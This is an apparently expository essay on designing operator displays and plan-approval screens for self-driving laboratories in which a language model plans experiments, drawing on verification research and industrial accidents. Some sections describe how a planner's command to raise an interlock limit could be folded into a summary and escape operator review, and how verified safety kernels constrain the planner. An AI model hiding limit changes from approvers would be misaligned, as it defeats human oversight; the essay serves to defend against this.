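Suppose the plan also contains one command to raise the vessel's interlock temperature from 70 °C to 78 °C, so that the interlock does not interrupt the faster run. A designer who groups commands by purpose might put this one under "Prepare vessel for faster dosing", next to priming the pump. The plan has more than 70 commands, and this one changes none of the readings in the vessel.

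It does change how much can go wrong after the interlock acts. When the pump stops at 70 °C, the contents can absorb another 100 kilojoules before reaching the 80 °C limit. Ignoring cooling, that is the heat from about 109 seconds' worth of unreacted reagent. When the pump stops at 78 °C, they can absorb only 20 kilojoules, or about 22 seconds' worth.

An operator who approves a summary accepts steps they have not seen. This is reasonable as long as a person or a protection can still catch a bad step later, before it does much damage. It follows that a designer should not fold a step into a summary if the step:

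- is irreversible, so that catching the mistake later does not help;
- brings in a hazard that was not there before;
- changes a limit, so that an alarm or interlock responds later or not at all;
- disables a protection.

This rule is inferred from the purpose of plan approval and needs testing before anyone relies on it. It would keep the interlock command on its own line, with the old and new values. That doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' advice about mixing levels, since the command would be a separate cue beside the list of tasks.

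Applying the rule takes some judgement. All twelve transfers are technically irreversible, because nobody can remove a catalyst once it has mixed with the contents of a vial. But the worst result is twelve wasted vials, and warning about every such step would soon fill the screen. A designer could reasonably set a threshold of harm below which irreversible steps may share a line.

New hazards are harder for software to detect than changed limits. Software can identify a command that alters an interlock by reading the command alone. But whether a 10% rise in dosing is dangerous depends on the cooling load, so the software has to predict the effect from the vessel's current state.

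A check on single steps can also miss their combined effect. If the language model raises the dosing rate twelve times by 1%, each increase looks trivial, but a cooling load that starts at 92% passes 100% at the ninth increase. The software therefore needs to check the total effect of a group of steps before it shows the group as one line.

### Understanding against workload

Rather than grouping steps by hand, a designer could let an algorithm look for the best grouping. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a method that treats this as a trade-off between how much a description reveals and how complicated it is. The algorithm looks for groups that

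maximise I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

where:

- **X** is the full detail. For a plan, this would be the individual steps.
- **Z** is the simplified description, such as the lines on the screen.
- **Y** is what the person needs to predict, such as the harm a step could do.
- **I(Y;Z)** is informativeness, the number of bits that the description gives about Y.
- **I(X;Z)** is complexity, the number of bits of the original detail that it keeps.
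- **β** is the price put on complexity. A higher β produces fewer, broader groups.

If everything falls into one group, the complexity is zero. Eight equally common groups carry three bits.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. Participants tried to understand a reward function, the rule that sets how many points an agent gets for each choice. In one experiment the points depended on the squares of a five-by-five grid, and in the other on colours. Participants saw a map that merged the squares or colours into one to eight regions. They then ranked features by importance, planned a high-scoring path through a grid, and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Each experiment produced usable data from 45 participants.

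In place of informativeness, the researchers used distortion, which is the average squared error when someone predicts the points from the simplified map as well as possible. They expected people to understand less as distortion rose, and to report more work as complexity rose. To separate the two effects, they included maps with irrelevant groupings, such as vertical strips, which could be just as complex as a good map but much less useful. The correlations were:

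| Reward function | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smoothly varying | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smoothly varying | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The evidence linking distortion to understanding is stronger than the evidence linking complexity to workload. Workload rose significantly with complexity in only one of the four cases when each was analyzed separately, but it did so in both experiments when the researchers pooled each experiment's two cases and accounted for differences between participants.

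The path scores in the colour experiment were still inconclusive. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some people found the best path by guessing. Participants also had to apply what they had learned from a colour map to a separate grid, whereas in the other experiment the map and the task shared one grid. A plan display might likewise work better if it marked each task on a picture of the equipment.

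The participants worked online with no time limit, looked at a fixed picture, and did not have to monitor a process. The researchers also knew the true reward function, which the algorithm needs to form good groups. A laboratory would have to supply an equivalent measure of harm for every step.

### How an average can hide a dangerous step

Even with such a measure, the method can fold away the step that matters most. Take 1,000 steps, and give each a score for the harm it could do. Of these, 500 are harmless and score 0, 499 could waste a sample and score 1, and one could overheat the vessel and scores 10. The screen has room for two groups. It could separate the harmless steps from the rest, or the dangerous step from the rest:

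| Grouping | Informativeness | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless steps / all others | 1 bit | 0.08 |
| Dangerous step / all others | 0.01 bits | 0.25 |

The grouping in the first row does better on both measures, even though it puts the dangerous step with 499 steps that could at worst waste a sample. The dangerous step is so rare that predicting it badly hardly affects the average. Sanneman and colleagues prefer distortion partly because informativeness does not reflect that some errors are worse than others. In this example, separating the dangerous step would do better on distortion if the step's score were 17 or more, while informativeness would stay the same whatever the score.

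A designer could raise the scores of dangerous steps until the algorithm separated them, but the score needed depends on how many other steps there are and how much they vary. It seems simpler to always show the steps that should stay visible and let the algorithm group only the rest. The trade-off between understanding and workload then applies only to steps that are acceptable to omit.

### Telling operators only what they do not know

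Another way to shorten a description is to leave out what the operator already knows. Researchers in automated planning call this model reconciliation. Sanneman and colleagues cite *Plan explanations as model reconciliation*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and others (2019), among methods that can vary how much information each user gets. The system has a model of the task and an estimate of the operator's model. If its plan would look wrong to the operator, it searches for the smallest set of differences between the two models that it could explain to make the plan look right.

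Suppose an operator expects a robot to fetch catalyst from the nearest bottle, and the robot goes to one further away. The operator's model of the situation may differ from the robot's in many details, but the operator needs to know only that the nearest bottle is empty. A full account of the plan would make that fact harder to find.

The method normally treats the system's model as correct. In the dosing example, the system is wrong and the operator, who has just read 92% on the screen, is right. Reporting the difference is still useful, because a message such as "this plan assumes a cooling load of 70%" lets the operator correct the system. A designer would have to word the message as an assumption to check, because some operators might doubt their own reading if the screen presented the 70% as a fact.

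Sado and colleagues describe a related approach that compares the system's model with measurements instead of with the operator's beliefs. The planner produces expected states along with the plan, and a controller checks them as the plan proceeds. When an expectation fails, the software generates an explanation and may choose a new goal. In the vessel example, the controller would detect the mismatch between the expected 70% and the measured 92% before the dosing step began. This check requires no knowledge of the operator, but it catches only false assumptions that someone has written down and a sensor can measure.

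Model reconciliation has no such independence, because the system has to infer the operator's mental model, perhaps from training records or from which screens the operator has opened. Hastie and colleagues point out that a team's members change from shift to shift, and so does what they know. If the system's model of the operator includes the raised interlock because the previous shift approved it, the explanation will leave it out, even if the current operator doesn't know about it.

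Overestimating what operators know is worse than underestimating it, because the system then leaves out something they need and they have no way to tell that it is missing. Underestimating wastes some of their time on repetition. Even a correct estimate would not always help, because the method looks for differences that affect whether the plan seems right. An operator who thinks the interlock is still at 70 °C may find the faster run sensible, in which case the system has nothing to explain. The system should therefore show the new interlock setting regardless of its estimate of what the operator knows.

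## When a simplified display provably keeps what safety needs

The advice so far on what to keep on a screen relies on the designer's judgement. When a machine's behaviour fits in a small diagram, the designer can instead check a simplified display by exhaustive calculation. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) tests whether a display carries enough information for a given task, using an aircraft autopilot as its main case. *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (Heymann and Degani, 2007) adds an algorithm that finds the smallest display that passes the test.

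### The machine, the task and the displayed model

The method describes everything as state machines. A state machine is a list of states and a table of the events that move the machine from one state to another. The designer writes down three things:

- **The machine:** every state and event, including the changes the automation makes by itself.
- **The task:** groups of states that the operator has to tell apart. States that make no difference to the task share a group.
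- **The displayed model:** the simpler machine that the operator works with. It consists of the labels on the screen and what the operator has learned about how each one can change.

Take the dosing pump of the example vessel, and suppose that its interlock lets the pump restart once the vessel has cooled to 65 °C. The pump has five states. In the table, a dash means that the event changes nothing:

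| Pump state | Operator presses hold | Vessel reaches 70 °C | Vessel cools to 65 °C | Operator presses resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | – | – | – |
| Slow dosing | Held by operator | Held by interlock | – | – |
| Fast dosing | Held by operator | Held by interlock | – | – |
| Held by operator | – | – | – | Slow dosing |
| Held by interlock | – | – | Slow dosing | – |

Starting a run also switches the pump from idle to slow dosing, and finishing a run returns it to idle. The planning software can switch the pump between slow and fast dosing at any time.

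The operator sometimes opens the feed line to change a filter. For that task, the operator needs to know whether the pump is running and which events would start it. The task therefore begins with two groups of pump states, running and stopped.

### Error, blocking and augmenting states

Suppose the screen has three labels, "Idle", "Dosing" and "Hold", and operators have learned that a pump on hold stays stopped until someone presses resume. To check this display, the designer runs the machine and the displayed model side by side, feeds both the same events and records every pair of states they reach together. Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of faulty pair:

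| Kind of pair | Definition | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The displayed model puts the machine in the wrong task group | The model is still at "Hold" when the pump is dosing |
| Blocking state | The machine can make a change that the displayed model lacks | The vessel cools and the pump restarts by itself |
| Augmenting state | The displayed model contains a change that the machine will not make | The operator presses resume and the pump stays stopped |

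When the interlock has stopped the pump and the screen shows "Hold", this pair of pump state and display is both blocking and augmenting, and one more event turns it into an error state. Even if the screen switches to "Dosing" as soon as the pump starts, an operator who relied on "Hold" could already have the feed line open.

Better training would not fix this. Even if operators learned from the manual that some holds end when the vessel cools, they still could not tell which kind of hold was active. An operator who pressed the hold button may remember doing so, but whoever takes over on the next shift has only the label. Using one label for both holds is unsafe for this task, and similar confusion about modes has contributed to accidents.

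### Finding the smallest adequate display

The 2007 algorithm starts from the full machine and works out which states a display can merge. In outline, it does the following:

1. Mark every pair of states that belong to different task groups.
2. Mark any other pair if some event takes its two states to a pair that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new is marked.
4. Find the fewest groups that include every state and contain no marked pair, such that each event takes all the members of a group to the same group.

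The pump has ten pairs of states. Six of them combine a running state with a stopped one, so step 1 marks them. The remaining four are the pair of slow and fast dosing and three pairs of stopped states.

When the vessel cools, the interlock hold ends and the pump starts, but an idle pump and a pump on operator hold stay stopped, which marks two of the remaining pairs. When the operator presses resume, the operator hold ends but an idle pump stays idle, which marks another pair and splits the stopped group into three. Slow and fast dosing respond to every event in equivalent ways, so they can merge, and the next pass marks nothing.

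The pump therefore needs four labels: "Idle", "Dosing", "Held by operator" and "Held by interlock". The calculation also shows that three labels are too few, because any three-label display would have to merge a marked pair. A designer can cite this result when someone asks for a simpler screen.

Another option is to simplify the machine. If the interlock hold also lasted until someone pressed resume, the two holds would respond the same way to every event, and one "Hold" label would be adequate. The pump would also no longer start without warning, which seems worth the small delay.

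Whether slow and fast dosing can be merged depends on the task. The difference doesn't matter to someone changing a filter, but it could determine whether the jacket can keep the vessel cool. If the operator also has to prevent overheating, the two dosing states belong in different task groups from the start, and all five states need their own labels. The algorithm cannot detect that a designer defined the task too narrowly. Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy could help the designer avoid this mistake, since it provides a list of functions and limits to consider before defining the groups.

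### Safety margins

The pump has a handful of separate states, but temperature, pressure and cooling load vary continuously. *Safe-SDL* treats such quantities with a safe set, in which every margin h<sub>j</sub>(x) has to be at least 0. To compare margins measured in different units, a designer can divide each one by the whole distance from the shut-down condition to the limit:

| Quantity | Shut down | Now | Limit | Normalised margin |
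|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 20 °C | 62 °C | 80 °C | 18 / 60 = 0.30 |
| Pressure | 1.0 bar | 1.6 bar | 2.0 bar | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 |
| Cooling in use | 0% | 92% | 100% | 8 / 100 = 0.08 |

The average margin is 0.26, which looks comfortable. The minimum is 0.08.

The minimum is the safer summary because it is negative exactly when at least one margin is negative, so it is sufficient if the operator only needs to know whether the vessel is within its limits now. The average can be positive even when a limit has been exceeded. A vessel with margins of 0.50, 0.40 and −0.06 is past its cooling limit, yet its average is 0.28, higher than that of the vessel in the table.

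The choice of scale still affects which of several positive margins is the smallest, but it cannot make an unsafe state look safe, because dividing a margin by a positive number does not change its sign.

### Time to a limit, and what one number hides

An operator also needs to know how fast a margin is shrinking. If the cooling margin falls by 0.02 a minute, it will reach zero in

0.08 / 0.02 = 4 minutes,

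assuming the rate stays the same. If slowing the pump takes three minutes to bring the heat down, the operator has one minute left to decide.

The smallest margin does not always run out first. Suppose a vent blocks and the pressure margin starts to fall by 0.20 a minute, so that it will reach zero in two minutes, well before the cooling margin does. A screen that showed only the smallest margin would keep showing the cooling margin until the pressure margin dropped below it, about 13 seconds before pressure reached its limit.

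Two vessels can also have the same minimum margin of 0.08 and respond differently to the same step. In the example vessel, raising the dosing rate by 10% would take the cooling load from 92% to 101%. In another vessel, the 0.08 might be the pressure margin, with the cooling load at 60%. The same step would raise that load to 66%, and may do no harm if the pressure does not depend on the dosing rate. The minimum therefore has the same fault as the "Hold" label, because it shows two states as the same even though the same event leads to different outcomes in each.

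The four-minute figure also leaves out the planned step, which could use up the whole margin almost as soon as the extra reagent reacted. If a coolant thermometer may be wrong by 1 °C, as in the earlier example, the operator cannot be sure that the margin is positive.

A compact display could deal with most of this by showing three labelled figures: the smallest margin, the shortest time to a limit and the smallest margin predicted after the next planned step. It would still need to show the uncertainty. Experiments would have to test whether operators read the three figures correctly under pressure.

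### When a controller protects the margin

*Safe-SDL* recommends control barrier functions, a method in which a controller adjusts commands so that no margin reaches zero. In its common form, the controller lets a margin h fall no faster than a fixed fraction of its present size:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

With γ at 0.25 a minute, a margin of 0.08 may fall by at most 0.02 a minute, and a margin of 0.04 by at most 0.01. The controller checks the planner's command against this condition for every margin. If the command meets the condition, the controller passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that does.

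This keeps the displayed time to a limit constant as the margin shrinks. At a margin of 0.08 the display shows four minutes, and at 0.04 it still shows four minutes, because the controller has halved the permitted rate of fall. Four minutes after the first reading, the margin is about 0.03, and it never quite reaches zero. The operator cannot tell from the steady figure whether the process has settled or the controller is restricting the planner more and more. Showing the requested dosing rate beside the permitted one would let the operator tell the difference.

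The controller's guarantee holds only if some available command is always strong enough. That condition is hard to meet in chemistry, because stopping the pump does not remove reagent already in the vessel. In the earlier example of missing heat, the thermometer would show a margin of 18 °C, but if all the unreacted reagent reacted at once, the vessel would pass 80 °C whatever the pump did.

For this reason *Safe-SDL* distinguishes states within the limits from a "safety envelope" of states from which the system can be sure of staying within them. A useful display would measure the distance to the edge of the envelope. For the vessel with unreacted reagent, the calculation is

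80 − (62 + 19.2) = −1.2 °C.

The number is negative, although nothing has yet gone past a limit. To calculate it, the software needs an estimate of how much reagent is unreacted, and that estimate may be poor for a new reaction.

### How well the model has to match the machine

A proof about a display applies only to the model of the system, so small omissions from the model can matter. In the five-state pump model, the interlock acts only while the pump is dosing, and there is no state in which the operator and the interlock are both holding the pump. This could happen in a real vessel if the operator put the pump on hold and the remaining reagent then heated the contents to 70 °C.

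Suppose the screen shows "Held by operator" at this point. The operator presses resume, but nothing happens because the interlock is still active. The operator suspects a blockage and opens the feed line. Then the vessel cools and the pump starts. The reasoning in the original proof was correct, but the model was missing a state. If the designer adds that state and runs the algorithm again, it produces five labels instead of four.

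In their 2013 review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu say that every kind of formal verification has this problem of model validity. An inaccurate model can hide real problems or show ones that the real system does not have.

Verification is also limited by the size of the model. Bolton and colleagues explain that the number of combined states grows so quickly as a model gains elements that a computer can run out of memory or time. Forty pumps with five states each have 5<sup>40</sup> combinations, or about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If the pumps do not affect each other, a designer can check one and reuse the result, but this does not work for vessels that interact through a shared coolant supply. Verification tools can handle larger models by representing many states compactly or skipping redundant ones, but the number of states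 can still grow too large to check.

Continuous quantities are harder still. The 2013 review puts the limit for automated techniques at about half a dozen continuous variables, and one vessel's temperature, pressure, cooling load and unreacted reagent already make four. More than a decade later, *Safe-SDL* still describes verification of mixed discrete and continuous systems as computationally intensive at practical scale. Dividing a quantity into bands, such as cooling below 80%, from 80% to 90% and above 90%, makes the model smaller, but the designer then has to make sure that no band mixes states that need different responses.

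Engineers can avoid some of these limits with theorem proving, in which an expert guides software through a mathematical proof. Bolton and colleagues think this takes highly trained people a lot of work and is less likely than an exhaustive search to uncover behaviour the expert did not anticipate, because the expert chooses what to prove. When a property fails, an exhaustive search also produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. For the three-label screen, that sequence would be "dosing, vessel reaches 70 °C, vessel cools, pump starts", which a designer can show to an operator without explaining the mathematics.

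### Later verification work

Other researchers have checked different properties of interfaces. Bolton and colleagues describe four categories of property proposed by Campos and Harrison: whether users can reach a given interface state, whether an action leads to visible feedback, whether the interface supports a particular goal, and whether it behaves reliably. In one study, Campos and Harrison modelled a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states and examined how to get from each state to every other. That makes 2,862 ordered pairs, more than anyone would test by hand.

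Most checks of this kind analyse the interface without modelling the person using it. They can show that every button press produces feedback, but not that the feedback lets the operator predict what the pump will do next, which is what Degani and Heymann test. Some researchers also model the operator's task and possible mistakes. Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, add the likelihood of each mistake, which helps a designer decide what to fix first when a search finds several sequences of errors that cause harm.

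*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) applies verification to an agent's account of its own tasks. The agents are built from beliefs, desires and intentions, and are written in a language that originally deleted a task when it could go no further, so someone watching the task list could not tell whether the task had succeeded or failed. The paper instead gives each task one of four statuses: pending, active, success or failure.

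The display also includes a progress estimate, which is the agent's current step number divided by the number of steps in its sequence. An agent on the third of four steps is at 75%. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step alternative, the estimate drops to 40%, which is a useful sign that the plan has changed. The estimate doesn't show how much time remains, because it counts steps equally and a laboratory step may take a second or a whole night.

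Another rule makes the agent send its location to a human teammate when it believes it has parked after an engine failure. Archibald and colleagues tested these features on a 44-state model of a delivery drone. They verified that completed tasks eventually show success, that blocked tasks eventually show failure, and that the belief about parking always leads to the task of sending the location. The last guarantee depends on the agent's belief, so a drone that lands without registering that it has landed will not send its location.

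The proof can establish that the software reports the chosen information correctly, but choosing what to report still depends on studying the people who will use it. The paper leaves it to a future survey to determine what they most need to see.

### Enough information, and whether anyone understands it

Degani and Heymann's test assumes an operator who reads each label, notices each change and remembers what it implies. A pump display would therefore pass whether its labels were "H1" and "H2" or "Held by operator" and "Held by interlock". It would also pass if the labels were in small grey type at the edge of a crowded screen.

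The test is therefore more useful for rejecting displays than for approving them. If two states look the same but need different responses, even a perfect operator will sometimes choose wrongly, so the designer can reject the display without an experiment. If the display passes, a perfect operator could succeed, but the designer still has to find out how well real operators perform with it.

The smallest correct set of labels gives the operator fewer things to remember, but the groups of merged states may not match any idea that people already have. The four pump labels happen to be natural, but in a larger machine the algorithm could merge states that have nothing in common except how they respond to the listed events. The designer might then do better to keep one or two extra labels that operators find easier to learn.

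### Planners that have no small state machine

A state machine describing a language model that plans experiments would be too large to use. The model's next output depends on all the text in its input and on billions of learned numbers, and the same request can produce different plans. *Safe-SDL* notes that methods for verifying neural networks do not yet scale to the models used in self-driving laboratories. It suggests leaving the planner unverified and verifying the small components that every command must pass through: a "safety kernel" that authorises commands, and the controllers that enforce equipment limits.

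This reply works well for the pump. The five-state model already allows the planner to switch between slow and fast dosing at any time, for any reason. Since the check covers every possible order of events, the four labels remain adequate however badly the planner chooses. A designer doesn't have to predict the planner's behavior, as long as the planner can reach the pump only through the verified components.

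But the operator who approves a plan must judge what the plan is meant to do. A proof about the executor covers what the equipment could do next, not whether the plan makes sense. If the language model wrote its dosing step when cooling was at 70%, a verified kernel with a good model of the jacket would block the step once cooling reached 92%. But it would not detect that the same outdated assumption had also led the language model to choose the wrong reagent for a later step.

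Some hazards have no margin for the kernel to check. *Safe-SDL* lists incidents reported from self-driving laboratories, including cases in which a system misidentified a material and combined incompatible reagents. The temperature, pressure and cooling could all have been normal when the robot picked up the wrong bottle. According to the paper, analysis of such incidents typically reveals gaps in the specified limits, sensors that did not measure the relevant quantity, or poor validation of the generated procedure. A proof takes the limits and sensors as given, so it would not have revealed the first two problems.

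The planner may also be able to change the equipment that the proof covers. If the executor accepts a command to raise the interlock threshold from 70 °C to 78 °C, the verified model no longer matches the equipment. The designer can either make the executor reject such commands from the planner or verify the system for every setting the planner might choose. Rejecting them is simpler and would sacrifice little flexibility, since a person can still change the setting.

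*Safe-SDL* argues that an error has to get past several independent layers before it causes physical harm. The layers are less independent if they share a sensor. A faulty coolant thermometer could give the kernel, the controller and the operator's screen the same wrong temperature, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. The paper advises requiring agreement between independent sensors, which addresses this problem provided the screen also shows when they disagree. The code that draws the screen needs testing too, because verified components usually make up a small part of a system and ordinary testing has to cover the rest, including sensor drivers and communications.

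Even so, verifying the executor should make plan approval easier. If the executor provably blocks any step that would break a limit it can measure, operators can spend less time checking numbers. The approval screen can then give more space to what the executor cannot check, such as whether the bottle's contents match the plan.

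## What accident reports say about misleading displays

A proof about a display assumes an attentive operator. The operators in the three accidents below were tired, busy or mistaken about how their equipment worked, and their displays made their mistakes harder to notice. In each case, official investigators worked out what the crew could see and compared it with what was happening.

### Three Mile Island: a command shown as a state

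On 28 March 1979, a pump that supplied cooling water stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve stuck open after the pressure fell, and for more than two hours the water that cooled the fuel escaped through it.

During the Three Mile Island accident, operators believed that a valve had closed because a light on the control panel indicated that it had. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Without a sensor on the valve itself, the light could not show whether the valve had closed. The Commission also found that the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

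The operators could have caught the mistake from other instruments. BTW Media lists unusually hot drain pipes, falling coolant pressure, rising radiation in the containment building and a sump filling with water. But the operators also trusted the misleading water level in the pressuriser. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the US nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, the instruments suggested that the valve was closed and too much water was going into the reactor. These two indications supported each other, so the operators did not replace the escaping water.

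The commission also blamed training and procedures. Operators had received no specific training on the dangers of saturation, when the coolant is about to boil, although the plant's owner believed saturation had occurred in an incident the year before. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the backup valve on the same line, a fact that even an operator who doubted the light would have needed to know.

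### Texas City: a balance split across two screens

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. It happened during the restart of a 170-foot distillation tower, which separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for over three hours while none came out. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, escaped through a vent stack and caught fire.

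The operator at the control board had a level reading, but the instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. Above that span it should have stayed at its maximum. Because of faulty calibration, the reading drifted down as the tower filled:

| Time | Level shown | Height this implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
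| 12:42 | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The operator thought the falling level was normal, because in his experience it dropped as the tower heated up. Two alarms should have made him doubt it. One, set at 72%, had been active since 3:09 that morning, but crews routinely filled the tower past that point during start-ups and expected it to sound. The other, set at about 78%, never went off. Nobody in the crew knew its setting, so nobody realised it had failed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The tower also had a glass gauge for checking the level by eye, but it had been too dirty to read for several years.

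The flow readings could have shown that liquid was building up in the tower. At 10:10, it was entering at 20,000 barrels a day. The outflow reading was 4,100 barrels a day, although the outlet valve was shut and the true figure was probably zero. Even with that false reading, the difference was 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 barrels an hour. But the inflow and outflow were on different screens, and the software did not calculate the difference. The CSB concluded that this layout made it harder for the operator to see that he needed to send liquid to storage.

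This is good evidence that displays should show balances, since a balance would have revealed the problem despite a faulty level reading and a faulty flow reading. The operator might still have explained away part of the gap, because he expected some liquid to go into filling the connected equipment. He also knew that the outlet valve was shut, because he had closed it himself after a confused instruction about where to send the product, but nothing prompted him to combine that fact with the feed rate.

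He did start to worry about the missing outflow, and began opening the valve at 12:42. Liquid started to leave at 12:59. By then it was hot, and it warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, which helped the tower's contents expand. The tower overflowed at 13:14. A display of the balance could have alerted him more than two hours earlier, when stopping the feed would have been enough.

The CSB found many other causes. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five or six hours a night. He was running three units alone, which took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in normal conditions. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and no one with similar experience replaced him. BP's training did not cover the importance of calculating a material balance, and its central training staff had shrunk from 28 to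 eight. Supervisors had approved the start-up knowing the level instrument needed repair.

British investigators had found a similar screen layout after explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. The control system showed the process in separate sections, with no overview and no material balance. In 1997 the UK's Health and Safety Executive recommended that such systems include an overview and, where appropriate, a summary of the material balance.

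### Asiana flight 214: a mode shown without its consequence

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident partly to mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. The pilots mistakenly thought that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, was controlling their speed.

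NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes how the pilot's actions during the approach put the autothrottle in a mode that does not control airspeed. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has selected, and less than a minute earlier the pilot had selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft therefore began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to the mode that does not control airspeed, called HOLD.

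A 777 shows its active modes as short labels at the top of each pilot's main display. In this mode, the autothrottle's label is "HOLD". None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change, and even if they had, they could not have learned from the label what it meant for their speed.

According to NTSB investigator William Bramble, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot expected the autothrottle to resume controlling the speed after his manual adjustment. He also relied on a feature that automatically engages the autothrottle when the aircraft gets too slow. That feature works when the autothrottle is off but not when it is in HOLD, which few people would guess from the label. Switching the autothrottle off would therefore have given the pilot more protection than leaving it in HOLD.

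In Degani and Heymann's terms, the pilot's model contained a change that the machine would not make. A separate label fixed the ambiguous "Hold" on the dosing pump, but here the mode already had its own label. A designer could add the consequence to the label, for example "HOLD – NO SPEED PROTECTION", or remove the exception so that the protection works in every mode. Removing the exception is safer if it causes no other problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the label.

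The airspeed display was working, and at 500 feet its reading looked right because the aircraft was flying at its target speed of 137 knots. But the aircraft was also slowing down with its engines at idle, and descending at 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 would have kept it on course. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. According to the NTSB's presentation slides, the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

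The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruising, when the plane has plenty of height to recover. The NTSB concluded that an alert for landing may need to account for altitude and the engines' response time as well as airspeed. A fixed threshold for the example vessel's cooling load would have a similar weakness.

The pilots also came close to restoring speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle returns to controlling speed if both flight directors, which display steering guidance, are off at the same time. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning one back on. On this flight the two were never off at the same moment, so the autothrottle did not resume controlling speed. The pilots had no reason to think that the timing mattered.

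Mode displays remained a concern after the accident. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, warned operators of 777s and 787s in *Autopilot Flight Director System* (2022) that crews might mismanage the mode display if the system stayed in altitude hold at take-off. The FAA did not consider this unsafe enough to order a change.

### The US rule on predictable equipment

A US regulation, 14 CFR 25.1302, covers this kind of confusion in the cockpits of transport aircraft. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations:

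- Controls and information must be clear and unambiguous, and precise enough for the task.
- Crews must be able to use them in a way that fits how urgent, frequent and long the task is.
- Crews must be able to tell what effect their actions have, if safe operation depends on it.
- The behaviour of equipment, where it matters to operations, must be "predictable and unambiguous" and must let the crew intervene appropriately.

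The FAA published this rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, on 3 May 2013, two months before the Asiana crash, so the crash did not prompt it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the rule was meant to reduce crew errors caused by equipment design and help crews detect and manage the errors they still make, and also to remove differences between US and foreign standards. The European version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, has almost the same wording.

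If the rule applied to all three accidents, the interfaces would fail different parts of it. The light at Three Mile Island was ambiguous, because the operators could take it to mean either that the valve had closed or that it had received a signal to close. At Texas City, the operator could reach both flow readings, but the layout was poorly suited to comparing them. The autothrottle's HOLD mode is harder to judge. It always behaves the same way, but pilots can predict it only if they know every exception as well as the usual behaviour, so whether it fails depends on which pilots the rule has in mind.

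One way to find out whether pilots understand an exception in the automation is to ask them. Writing for Informa Markets, a participant in the NTSB's final board meeting recalls asking a US airline's head of 777 training how well pilots had understood the exception before the accident, and being told it was "not well understood at all". Even the instructor who taught the Asiana captain's class had not known about it. Four years after the crash, the same writer asked a United Airlines captain whether the autothrottle would engage by itself in HOLD, and he answered incorrectly. These are anecdotes, but a regulator could ask a proper sample of crews the same question before approving a design. The advisory circular that the FAA issued with the rule recommends evaluating system behaviour along with controls and displays.

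The rule has no legal force in a self-driving laboratory, but it would be a useful checklist. A dosing controller with a few well-defined modes could meet the requirement for predictable behaviour, but a language model that plans experiments probably could not. The designer would therefore have to apply the requirement to the components that limit the model.

### Display design, training or management

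Investigators of all three accidents have disagreed about how much to blame the operators. Some investigators of Three Mile Island concluded that the fundamental cause was operator error, because the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The Kemeny Commission agreed that leaving it on would have kept the accident minor, but did not think this explained why the operators had turned it down. It pointed to factors that had confused them.

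BP and the CSB emphasised different causes. Control Engineering's *Texas City refinery accident investigation* reports that BP's list of critical factors began with a failure to follow procedures, which led to the overfilling. BP also listed the position of the trailers where people died and the outdated vent stack. The CSB agreed that the crew had departed from the procedure, but found that crews had also done so in most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years. Because such departures were common, they explain little about why this start-up ended in disaster. The CSB considered the underlying causes to be organisational, including years of cost-cutting.

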